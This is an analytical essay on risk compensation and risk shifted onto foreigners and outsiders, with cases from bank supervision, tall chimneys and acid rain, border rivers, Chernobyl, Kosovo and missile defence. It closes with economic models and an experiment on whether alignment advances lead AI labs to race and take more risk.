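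Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2013), in *Supervising cross-border banks*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model and tested it on data from the financial crisis. Supervisors acted later on banks with more foreign deposits and assets, and earlier on banks with more foreign shareholders. On the economics site VoxEU, they described a sample of 54 banks in which governments intervened in 2008 or 2009. They judged how late each intervention came by the price of insuring against the bank's default, which rises as investors see failure as more likely. By this measure, Germany's Commerzbank got help early and America's Wachovia got it late.

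Beck and colleagues found that foreign shareholding was associated with earlier intervention, which fits the idea that supervisors put their own country first. Intervention in international banks can also come late because the banks are often large and complicated, and their home and host countries may disagree over what to do. But that complexity alone should cause delay whether the foreigners are depositors or shareholders. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered 54 banks, all of which eventually needed help.

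In this account, foreigners can lose more even if bankers don't change their behaviour. Making bankers pay for the risks they take would not remove the supervisor's reason to wait, because the supervisor answers to voters and taxpayers at home.

However, bankers seem to respond to the rules they face at home. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 European countries. Banks had lower lending standards abroad if their home country restricted their activities more tightly or made it easier for competitors to enter the market. Higher minimum capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but more weakly. In an article about the research, *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, Popov (2012) suggests that reducing risk-taking in one market may simply push it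 into another.

Only part of this concerns strict regulation. Easier entry increases competition, which reduces profits at home and may lead banks to look for better returns elsewhere. Lower lending standards also don't necessarily mean losses for foreigners. Some of the extra loans probably went to good firms that a cautious bank would have turned away, and when a loan fails, the bank takes the first loss. If the losses cause the bank to fail, a guarantor in its home country may have to cover them.

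Ongena and colleagues found that the effects of the rules were stronger where supervision at home was less efficient. Home supervisors have good reason to look at foreign loans, because a bank that loses enough money abroad may need rescuing at home. They have less reason to worry about a foreign town whose firms have borrowed more than they can repay.

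## Whether protected states expose foreign populations to more danger

A government that has protected its own people from a dangerous activity has less reason to restrain it, even if the activity still endangers people abroad. Bank supervisors seem to restrain banks less when losses would fall on foreigners. Pollution, nuclear accidents and war can physically harm foreigners, but that harm counts as shifted risk only if protecting people at home increased it.

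Foreign populations also differ in whether they can punish a state for harming them. A state that endangers *rivals* also endangers itself because they can retaliate, but *neutrals* have no way to punish it.

### Tall chimneys and acid rain

After the London smog of 1952, Britain built its new power stations in the countryside and gave them tall chimneys, which released sulphur dioxide high above the ground. Other European countries did much the same. According to the European Environment Agency, emissions rose with electricity use in the 1960s while the air at ground level gradually improved, partly because chimneys were now more than 100 metres tall. The wind carried the gas abroad, where it fell as acid rain, although the electricity industry had been confident that dilution would make it harmless. *Acid Rain*, a factsheet for schools by Better Planet Education, puts Britain's share of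 the acid rain that fell on Norway at 16% or more.

The US Clean Air Act gave power companies a reason to build tall chimneys. It limited how much pollution the air could contain, and officials checked this with local monitors at ground level, so a plant could help its area comply either by emitting less or by sending its smoke higher. According to GAO's *Air Quality* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, the United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. A tall chimney doesn't reduce emissions, and it gives the gases more time to turn into ozone and fine particles. In 1977 Congress told states to stop giving plants credit for any height beyond what was needed to keep smoke from being dragged down near the plant.

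About a third of the tall chimneys that GAO counted in 2010 stood in five states along the Ohio River Valley. GAO examined the harm only to other American states, though Canada was also downwind. Canada also used tall chimneys to send pollution elsewhere. After the nickel smelter at Sudbury, Ontario, got a taller chimney, plants began to grow again nearby, while the same quantity of pollution added to acid rain across eastern North America.

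The harm a tall chimney adds depends on what the government would have done without it. In this invented example, a *scrubber* is equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, and the figures are in millions of pounds a year.

| Option | Equipment | Damage at home | Damage abroad | Cost to the home country | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chimney | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Tall chimney | 5 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 85 |
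| Short chimney and scrubber | 40 | 7 | 3 | 47 | 50 |

A government that cares only about its own people chooses the tall chimney, which does £30 million more damage abroad than the short one. If tall chimneys were impossible, the same government would buy the scrubber, because it would cost its own people £47 million, compared with £70 million for the short chimney. The scrubber would leave only £3 million of damage abroad, £57 million less than the tall chimney.

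Britain's history fits the second comparison fairly well. Britain had led the world in scrubbing technology, but after it adopted tall chimneys it installed no scrubbers for more than thirty years. In 1986, under heavy pressure from Scandinavia, the government authorised them for 6,000 megawatts of existing power stations. But scrubbers were expensive, and even without tall chimneys Britain might have put up with dirtier air at home rather than pay for them.

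Tall chimneys carry smoke away from the people nearby, so they shifted harm to people downwind, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the damage came from their height. British power stations produced about half of the country's sulphur emissions, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1977), but the study the minister described had not estimated how much of the sulphur that crossed borders came from tall chimneys. The experts GAO interviewed also had difficulty isolating the effect of height, because how far smoke travels depends on the weather and the smoke's temperature as well.

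### Rivers near borders

River pollution is a better measure of whether governments care less about harm once it leaves the country. If a government cared equally about foreigners and citizens, its rivers would be no dirtier where the next town downstream is foreign than where it is domestic.

The economist Hilary Sigman tested this in *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), using United Nations data on *biochemical oxygen demand*, the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down waterborne waste, much of it sewage. Sigman compared monitoring stations on international rivers with stations on rivers that stay within one country, and concluded that upstream countries may be letting pollution rise substantially at their neighbours' expense. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, give Sigman's published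 estimate as 40% more pollution where rivers leave a country.

The 40% estimate is uncertain. The data came from 291 stations, of which only 96 were near a border or on a river that forms one, and Sigman warned that the results changed when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between countries. If countries with many shared rivers also treat less of their sewage everywhere, a simple comparison will overstate the border's effect. Selective reporting could instead make the estimate too low, because upstream countries would rather report clean water.

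The United States provides a cleaner test, because all its states work under one federal water law but do most of the enforcement themselves. Grant and Langpap used monitoring sites that the government had picked at random, so states could not choose sites that would make their water look cleaner. Within 50 river miles of where a river leaves a state, water quality was 3.5% worse than in the interior, oversight of polluting firms was 38% worse, and conservation programmes were 9% worse. The difference in water quality is small, but the difference in oversight is hard to explain unless officials make less effort when another state would benefit.

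Governments may choose dam sites the same way. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) found more major dams in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country, though treaties and shared financing may reduce the difference.

In all these cases, geography already protects the people upstream, so we can't see how their behavior changes when they gain a new safety measure. The evidence therefore supports the claim that governments take less care over harm to outsiders, but not the further claim about protected states, that governments take even less care when their own people become safer.

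### Chernobyl's foreign victims

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine ran an experiment with the emergency cooling system switched off. Two explosions blew the roof off the reactor building, which had no containment structure to hold in the radiation. The fallout had reached Norway, Finland and Sweden by 28 April. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*, the Soviet government had told nobody, so the first sign of the accident abroad was contamination in Sweden.

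After the Chernobyl accident, foreign farmers were left with crops, milk and livestock they could not sell. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* collects claims for losses and expenses from press reports. Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day, and West Germany thought its damages might reach billions. One Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union for $730, and the state of Oregon said it would bill Moscow $73,000 for radiation tests. Poland lost about $1 million in May alone because the European Community had banned its food, contaminated or not.

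The Soviet Union didn't pay. Lawyers had expected this in May 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*. Governments compensated their own farmers instead. West German law required this, and the West German government demanded that the Soviet Union cover the cost. *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m* (Brady, 1998) reported that farmers in Wales, where the fallout hit sheep farms hardest, had received more than £8.9 million by 1998. Much of the loss therefore moved from foreign farmers to foreign taxpayers.

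Britain considered making a claim against the Soviet Union but hesitated. According to Malone, it feared setting a precedent that Scandinavian countries could use to claim against Britain for acid rain. A country that exports pollution has an interest in keeping liability weak, even when it is the victim.

Chernobyl was an externality, but it is a poor example of displacement because the Soviet state hadn't protected its own people either. By 2002, doctors had diagnosed more than 4,000 thyroid cancers among people who drank contaminated milk as children at the time of the accident, and the Chernobyl Forum (2005) concluded that radiation most likely caused a large fraction of them. The danger to Welsh sheep farmers was a spillover from a much greater danger to people living near the plant. Freedom from foreign lawsuits may have made Soviet planners slightly less careful, but they had accepted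 a reactor without containment in their own country, so having to compensate Welsh farmers for their lambs would probably not have changed their minds.

The secrecy did harm beyond that of the accident itself. If the Soviet government had announced the accident at once, people abroad could have taken precautions two days earlier, such as keeping cows off the grass. Soviet citizens needed the warning even more urgently.

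### Pilots and civilians over Kosovo

In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, the sociologist Martin Shaw (2004) argues that Western states have found a way of fighting that moves danger from their own soldiers to civilians. He calls it "risk-transfer war". Aircraft bomb from high altitude, where they are almost invulnerable, and local allies do as much of the ground fighting as possible. Military planners know that bombing from a distance will kill some civilians by mistake, so Shaw regards the transfer of risk as deliberate even though nobody intends any particular death.

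Shaw gives rough estimates of the deaths in four wars:

| War | Western troops killed by the enemy | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 250 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 3,750–9,900 |

The imbalance is striking, but it has the same flaw as Adams's ratio of pedestrian deaths to car occupant deaths. Better body armour would increase it by protecting soldiers, even if no more civilians were harmed.

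Kosovo is the best test of the claim because NATO protected its forces almost completely. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over the Serbian government's repression of Kosovo's Albanian majority. It sent no ground troops, and its pilots stayed above about 5,000 metres, where anti-aircraft fire was unlikely to reach them. Serbian fire killed nobody on NATO's side (Shaw, *The Kosovo war*, openDemocracy, 2009).

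Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* confirmed 90 incidents in which bombs killed civilians, and put the total between 488 and 527 deaths. If altitude was to blame, it should have mattered most when pilots had to identify moving targets, such as a column of vehicles that might carry soldiers or refugees. Seven incidents involved convoys or transport links in Kosovo, and attacks on mobile targets were among the deadliest of the war. Human Rights Watch raised the possibility that pilots had flown too high to identify these targets properly, but found too little evidence to decide.

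Many of the other deaths had causes unrelated to the pilots' safety. More than half of the deaths came from attacks on targets that Human Rights Watch (2000) considered illegitimate or questionable, and it counted cluster bomb attacks in this category. Cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, killed between 90 and 150 civilians. Nearly half of the incidents happened in daylight, when people were likely to be on the roads and bridges. NATO could have chosen other targets, or attacked bridges at night, without having pilots fly lower. The United States stopped using cluster bombs in mid-May, days after they killed civilians in the city of Nis.

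These causes overlap, so altitude may also have contributed to some deaths at questionable targets. But NATO could apparently have spared many of the 500 people at little or no risk to its pilots. That counts against Shaw's explanation, but hardly in NATO's favour, since it means some civilians died for reasons much less serious than protecting a pilot's life.

Shaw's argument is stronger about the decision to go to war. He writes that television pictures of dead soldiers had been the main political risk of war since Vietnam, and that a war with few Western deaths is easier for a government to start. Without a safe way to bomb, NATO might have stayed out of Kosovo, and its bombs would not have killed the 500. Or it might have invaded, which could have killed more civilians in the fighting or saved more Albanians from Serb forces. Whether the pilots' safety made outsiders worse off depends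 on which of these would have happened, and the death toll doesn't show that.

### Precision weapons

Defenders of this way of fighting reply that the technology protecting pilots also protects civilians. An accurate bomb lets a crew stay at a safe height and still hit a particular building, whereas earlier air forces destroyed whole districts. Shaw accepts much of this. The wars in the table killed far fewer civilians directly than Vietnam, Korea or the world wars did, and they probably killed more enemy fighters than civilians.

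The gain to civilians from precision weapons shrinks if commanders use them to attack places they would once have avoided, just as the gain from better brakes shrinks if drivers speed up. NATO used only precision-guided weapons in Belgrade, yet the city had as many deadly incidents as any other. That could be because commanders trusted the weapons enough to bomb a capital, or because Belgrade had many targets. To tell which, one would need to know how many strikes on Belgrade killed nobody, and how many strikes NATO would have ordered there with less accurate bombs.

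Shaw sets a stricter standard than whether a war kills fewer civilians than past wars did. He draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that soldiers must accept some risk, up to a limit, if it will save civilians. A war that kills fewer civilians than any before it can still transfer risk unfairly by this standard, if slightly more danger to the crews would have saved many lives on the ground.

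### What changes when foreigners can hit back

In the chimney example, the home country ignores the damage abroad. Suppose its neighbours can make it bear a share *r* of that damage, perhaps by restricting trade. The tall chimney then costs it 25 + 60*r* and the scrubber 47 + 3*r*. The scrubber becomes cheaper when *r* exceeds 22/57, or about 39%. The share *r* is close to zero for neutrals.

A country that trades heavily with a polluting neighbour has more ways to pressure it and more favours to offer. In *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, Sigman (2002) tested whether this makes rivers cleaner, using 73 of the border stations. Outside the European Union, at stations just inside the downstream country, twice as much trade was associated with about 10% less pollution. But stations on the upstream side, where a polluter's neglect should be easiest to see, showed no clear effect. Sigman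 called the overall effect small and not especially robust, so trade seems to give victims only a little leverage.

Military rivals have far more leverage, as long as they can reach the state that harms them. Yugoslavia couldn't reach NATO's cities or its high-flying aircraft. After NATO began bombing, Serb forces killed up to 10,000 Kosovo Albanians and drove about 1.5 million from their homes, by the figures Shaw cites. They had already been attacking Albanian villages for a year, so the bombing didn't start the violence, and the people who carried out the killings were responsible for them. But a state whose own forces are safe may still provoke an enemy into attacking other people within its reach.

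### Whether Iron Dome makes Israel bolder

Missile defence affects rivals in particular, because it weakens the retaliation they threaten. A shield could make its owner more willing to attack, but it could also let the owner tolerate attacks it would otherwise have to answer. Both effects appear in an invented example in which a shield stops 80% of incoming rockets. The state loses 12 units from fighting and another 10 from the enemy's retaliation, or 2 with the shield.

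| Aim of the offensive | Shield | Benefit | Cost of fighting | Retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop regular rocket fire | No | 30 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Stop regular rocket fire | Yes | 6 | 12 | 2 | −8 |
| Win some other advantage | No | 18 | 12 | 10 | −4 |
| Win some other advantage | Yes | 18 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

The shield's effect depends on why the state would fight. It reduces the damage from rocket fire so much that an offensive to stop the rockets is no longer worthwhile. But it makes an offensive for another purpose, such as destroying a weapons programme, attractive because the enemy can do less damage in return.

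Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. The Strategy Bridge argues that earlier governments could respond to rocket fire only by escalating, because their towns were exposed and ceasefires didn't last. The first large test supports this view. In November 2012, Israel bombed Gaza for a week but didn't invade, unlike in 2008–09, according to The National Interest's *Demystifying Iron Dome*. Some Israelis did take more risks because of the protection, ignoring the sirens and staying outside to photograph the interceptions.

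One war without an invasion is weak evidence that Iron Dome prevents invasions, and Israel invaded Gaza in 2014 with the system working, though it may have delayed that decision. People in Gaza, who had no such protection and no say in Israel's decisions, would have been safer if Iron Dome had reliably made invasions unnecessary. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) argue, partly on humanitarian grounds, that the laws of war should encourage such systems, which they would treat as a form of civil defence.

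The critics mostly worry about complacency. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome's success may inadvertently weaken Israeli deterrence*, two defence experts warn that intercepting 90% of rockets makes leaders complacent and tempts enemies to strike harder. Mosaic's *The Iron Dome Kept Israel Safe and Therein Lies Its Danger* (2023) applies the Peltzman effect to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, arguing that years of harmless rockets convinced Israel that Hamas could do little damage, so the country ignored the risk of a ground assault. This is a plausible case of the lulling effect, but the first victims were Israelis, so in road-safety terms it was an offset. People in Gaza were harmed in the war that followed, but a government without Iron Dome would surely have responded to such an attack too.

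Iran's missile attacks on Israel show how a shield can encourage either restraint or attack. In April 2024, Israel and its partners intercepted 99% of about 320 missiles and drones. President Biden reportedly told Israel's prime minister to "take the win", which Space4Peace's *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* gives as an example of a shield encouraging restraint. Israel's response that month was small. But the same article says that the defences had made Iran's missiles, its main deterrent, less effective. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran directly, an offensive of the kind in the last row of the table. Israel had other reasons to act, including Iran's nuclear programme and the weakness of Iran's allies, so the shield's contribution is uncertain. It at least made the attack less dangerous for Israel, although Iranian missiles still killed people in Israeli cities.

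### Golden Dome and the response of rivals

Israel's success encouraged the United States to plan a shield for its whole territory. President Trump ordered the project, now known as Golden Dome, in January 2025. The United States says the shield will defend the country against missiles from any adversary and help to deter an attack. In a joint statement that May, China and Russia condemned the project as deeply destabilising because, they said, it ignores the link between defence and the balance of offensive weapons.

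Rivals can reasonably fear even an imperfect missile shield. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads, and its opponent's shield can stop 50. If the country fires them all, 250 get through. But if the opponent strikes first and destroys 90% of them on the ground, only 30 are left, and the shield can stop every one. Because the shield is much more effective after a first strike, the weaker country may see it as preparation for one. Trump's order also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which makes it easier to see the shield that way. If the weaker country doubles its arsenal to 600, 60 warheads survive the same first strike and 10 get through.

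The real system is unlikely to offer that much protection, at least against a nuclear power. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) examined Israel's defence against Iranian ballistic missiles in 2024 for lessons about the American plan, Golden Dome. Israel stopped about 80–85% of the missiles, but it was defending a small area against conventional warheads without decoys or other countermeasures. Fetter and Wright concluded that Golden Dome was technically unfeasible and strategically misguided. Stopping four in five missiles saves many lives when the warheads are conventional, but it is far less adequate against nuclear warheads, because a single one can destroy a city.

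Rivals have to plan years ahead for what a missile shield might become, so it can cause an arms build-up even if it never works. An American president who overrated the shield might also take risks that a better-informed one would avoid. The threat of retaliation is the main thing that makes a nuclear state careful with its rivals, and Golden Dome is supposed to blunt that retaliation. Rivals can restore the threat by building more weapons, but neutral countries can't do anything similar. If the extra warheads were ever used, fallout would reach some neutral countries too, as it reached Wales from Chernobyl.

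## Whether alignment advances would lead AI labs to risk more at others' expense

Nobody has a record of how AI labs behave before and after an advance in alignment, so the argument that they would take more risk rests mostly on formal models of what a lab with certain aims would do. An experiment and some events in 2026 provide weak evidence about whether real people and companies behave that way.

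### A lab that chooses its own risk

Philip Trammell, whose defence of risk compensation included the spiked steering wheel, also built one of the simplest models of it. A single lab decides how capable an AI system to deploy. The system either causes a catastrophe, which gives the lab a payoff of 0, or turns out to be safe. The lab's decision depends on three quantities:

- *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have already done, such as published alignment research.
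- *C* is the capability of the system the lab deploys. Zero stands for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, and each extra unit is worth one unit to the lab.
- *k* is how much better the lab considers life without the risky system than the catastrophe.

In the model, the probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. It falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. With two units of safety work and one of capability, for example, it is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The lab's expected payoff is this probability multiplied by what the lab gets if nothing goes wrong:

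e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the capability that suits the lab best, compare the gain and the loss from adding a little more:

1. A small increase in C gains the lab e^(−C/S) per unit, because it enjoys the extra capability only if it survives.
2. The same increase makes survival less likely, which costs the lab e^(−C/S) × (C + k)/S per unit. The more the lab has to lose, the larger this cost.
3. The gain and the loss are equal when C + k = S. The lab therefore chooses C = S − k, or leaves C at zero if S is less than k.

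If k is 1, a lab with one unit of safety work stays at zero capability, and survival is certain. With two units, it chooses a capability of 1, and the probability of survival falls to 0.61. With four units, it chooses a capability of 3, and the probability falls to 0.47. If the lab had kept its capability at 1 when safety work rose from two units to four, the probability would have risen to 0.78.

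Trammell compares this to shopping. Better farming technology makes carrots cheaper, and a shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as substitutes may respond by buying more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, doubling the safety work in the model lets the lab have twice as much capability at the same risk, and the lab may respond by choosing more capability and a lower chance of survival. A lab with k = 0 would exactly double its capability and leave its chance of survival at 0.37. A lab with k = 1 starts out more cautious and more than doubles its capability, from 1 to 3 in the example.

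Aviation followed this pattern at first. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

How badly safety work backfires depends on the formula for survival, and nobody has derived that formula from data. In a discussion with a reader, Trammell also tried a survival probability of 1 − C²/S. With k = 1, the same three amounts of safety work give survival probabilities of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.81, so safety work still makes catastrophe more likely, but only slightly.

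### People outside the lab

Trammell's model contains only the lab. The last two columns of the table, which are not part of Trammell's work, add an outsider who would die in the same catastrophe and also values life without the risky system at 1, but gains nothing from the lab's extra capability. The outsider's expected payoff is therefore the probability of survival.

| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Lab's expected payoff | Outsider's expected payoff | Share of the lab's gain the outsider needs to break even |
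|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.89 | 0.47 | 37% |

Each advance in safety leaves the lab better off and the outsider worse off. The lab accepts more danger because it gets something in return. This isn't a foolish choice, and the lab can make it even if it cares about catastrophe as much as the outsider does.

Outsiders would probably gain something too, such as new medicines or cheaper goods. At four units of safety work, an outsider needs about 37% of the lab's gain to break even, from 0.47 × (1 + 3 × share) = 1. The required share falls as capability grows, so at ten units, where the lab would choose a capability of 9, the outsider would need only about 16%. People who expect the benefits of AI to spread widely can therefore accept the whole model and still welcome safety work. There is more reason to object for those who expect to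 lose a job or live under closer surveillance, because alignment doesn't reduce those harms and more capable systems could increase them.

Now suppose the lab misjudges the danger, believing that others have done twice as much safety work as they really have. With two real units of safety work, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival falls to 0.22. Its expected payoff is 0.89, less than the 1 it would have had by leaving capability at zero. Here the lulling effect hurts the lab as well as the outsider.

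Another of Trammell's readers thought the model misrepresented the disagreement between people who build AI and people who work on its safety, who want much the same things and mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trammell replied that this would change little if they disagreed only about the overall size of the danger. The overconfident lab, for example, underestimates the danger by the same proportion however much safety work exists, and more safety work still leads it to take more risk. A mistake about how much each further piece of safety work reduces the danger would matter more, because the lab could then respond too strongly to an advance, or hardly at all.

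### How much labs have left to give up

In the basic model, capability can rise without limit. Real labs run out of chips, money or ideas, so Trammell also considered a version with a maximum. If the maximum is 3, the lab reaches it at four units of safety work, when the probability of survival is 0.47. More safety work can't then lead the lab to increase capability, so the probability of survival recovers to 0.61 at six units and 0.74 at ten. Without the maximum, it would be 0.41 at ten units.

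Safety work therefore does harm until the lab stops holding back, after which it does good. Modern airliners already fly about as fast as is worthwhile, so making them safer mostly reduces crashes. Racing drivers hold back more, because a little extra speed can win a race, and Trammell cites studies of the American racing series NASCAR that found a strong compensation effect.

The outsider in the example never gets back to 1 because the starting point was a world with no risky AI, which may be the wrong comparison. If labs are already at their maximum, the realistic alternative to more safety work is the same capability with less safety, so the outsider gains from every safety advance.

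The effect on labs also depends on which systems the safety work improves. Trammell recommends looking for work that makes a moderately capable system, which a lab was going to deploy anyway, much safer without doing the same for a highly capable one that the lab is holding back. A technique that makes every system safer by the same proportion encourages labs to deploy more capable ones. Trammell adds that there are other good reasons to work on the most capable systems, including that fewer people may be doing so.

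Labs, like drivers, may take time to respond to safety advances, and until they do, the advances reduce the danger. A lab might also respond to outside safety research by cutting its own. Trammell treats this as a separate problem and leaves it out of the model, so the model may overstate how much safer outside research makes AI systems.

Trammell gives a possible real example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, and Trammell suggests it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. It also made chatbots much more useful, so a lab could have had commercial reasons to release them even if it felt no safer.

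### When labs compete

A lab in a race may take more risk than it would alone. The *safety-performance tradeoff model*, by Robert Trager and four colleagues, describes such a race. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version, introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers make a breakthrough in alignment and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

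In the model, the better a firm's system performs, the less safe the firm can make it. An alignment breakthrough raises the maximum safety at each level of performance, so a firm that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the more capable system is likely to win the market, so each firm gives up some or all of the added safety to build a more capable system than it would have dared to before.

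A hypothetical example shows how two labs can both lose by rushing. They compete for a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning if they go at the same speed, but if only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. Any lab that rushes may cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

| Chance that a rushing lab causes a disaster | Both are careful | Only one rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
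| 70% | 50 each | 24 for the one that rushes, 6 for the other | 4.5 each |
| 20% | 50 each | 64 for the one that rushes, 16 for the other | 32 each |
| 5% | 50 each | 76 for the one that rushes, 19 for the other | 45 each |

When rushing is very dangerous, each of the two labs does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Once an alignment advance lowers a rushing lab's chance of causing a disaster to 20%, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both then rush, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 100% to 64%, and each lab's expected payoff falls from 50 to 32. A second advance, which lowers the danger from each lab to 5%, raises the chance of avoiding a disaster to 90%, because the labs are already rushing and can't respond by taking more risk.

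In Trammell's model, the lab gains from the extra risk, but in this example both labs would rather be unable to rush, so they have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them both. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn with a similar conclusion. In their model, the race gets riskier with more firms, and firms may sincerely support regulation because it relieves the pressure to keep up with rivals.

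The example exaggerates how suddenly labs would respond, since it allows them only two speeds. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, a breakthrough can raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the breakthrough works and how firms win. Modeling Cooperation thinks such an increase is highly unlikely in practice. Competition can still cancel the whole benefit. Small advances do the most good when firms already operate at the highest performance they can reach, as firms that don't care about safety would. Firms that care somewhat may respond to a small advance by becoming more reckless. If the advance also helps researchers build more capable systems, even firms at their performance limit can take more risk.

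A related model suggests that beliefs about alignment could matter as much as alignment itself. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer that thinks safety is easy to achieve sees less need to devote computing power to it, so real progress in alignment could do harm if it led labs to think the rest of the problem was easier than it is. In the same model, cheap computing power makes a single developer safer if it creates a lead too large for rivals to challenge, but a small advantage can make the whole race more dangerous.

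### Three labs with a shared hazard

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives an illustrative example of a race between three labs, from an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this example, racing labs take 18 months to get from the first system to the second, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

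The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the advantage of arriving early so that racing labs would choose that speed. Only the figures for the common rule are results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

Labs race in this model for two main reasons. The first is what Gan calls the *hazard externality*. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, so each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps the full benefit of finishing sooner. The second is the commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes ahead of its rivals.

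These reasons make labs very reluctant to wait. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 0.12 means roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe. Labs that had to move together would accept another month's delay if it reduced the hazard by 0.0025, but a racing lab needs a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. The commercial prize accounts for about nine-tenths of that 0.083. Removing the reward for arriving early would lengthen the wait to 55 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 12%, even if each lab still ignored the danger to the others.

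Gan's model can also show what happens when safety research becomes more productive, which is close to the effect of an alignment advance. The third column of the table accounts for how the racing labs respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep their pace | Chance of catastrophe after labs speed up | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 75.0% | – |
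| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Twice | 31.6% | 44.0% | 29% |

Gan's labs do respond by taking more risk, but this cancels only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain, so outsiders still end up safer. The risk added by Trammell's lab more than cancelled the gain. The results probably differ partly because Gan's labs can save little time by taking more risk. They already put half of their computing power into research, and putting in 95%, the most the model allows, would only shorten the period from 18 months to 14.6.

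Neither pace is necessarily best for the public. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out customers' gains and any catastrophe losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Counting everyone who would die in a catastrophe would favour going more slowly than the common rule, though counting the patients who might get a cure sooner could favour going faster. The hazard externality in the model covers only the losses that labs impose on one another, and outsiders bear further losses that no lab counts.

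### A catastrophe that would kill the developers too

Human extinction would kill developers too, but this gives them a much weaker reason to be careful than the public has. If rushing adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, the expected loss is about 80 million of 8 billion people. A developer who cares only about their own survival counts this as an added 1% chance of one death. Most developers also care about their families, and many care about humanity, but even a developer who values a million other lives as much as their own would count only a small fraction of the loss.

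Competition weakens this reason further. Suppose a lab believes that its rivals will create a 20% chance of catastrophe whatever it does, and that joining the race would add only one percentage point to the danger its own people face. Joining also gives it a chance of winning, so it may join even if it would prefer that nobody raced. If every lab reasons this way, they all take part in a race that none of them wants. In the University of Chicago article, Dziuda uses this argument to explain why firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good.

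An alignment advance makes each lab's systems safer, which protects everybody, including the developers. But it can also lead a lab that had stayed out of the race to join, because the danger it would add by joining now looks small enough. Outsiders are worse off only if the extra racing adds more risk than the safer systems remove.

### An experiment with a simulated race

Experiments can test how people in a race respond to danger, though only for small stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and had each run a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted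 at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a 100-point prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If people take more risk when they have more protection, the groups with a lower maximum should have chosen unsafe development more often.

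In the planned comparison, the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. Its members chose unsafe development somewhat more often, but after the first round this difference wasn't significant either. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices.

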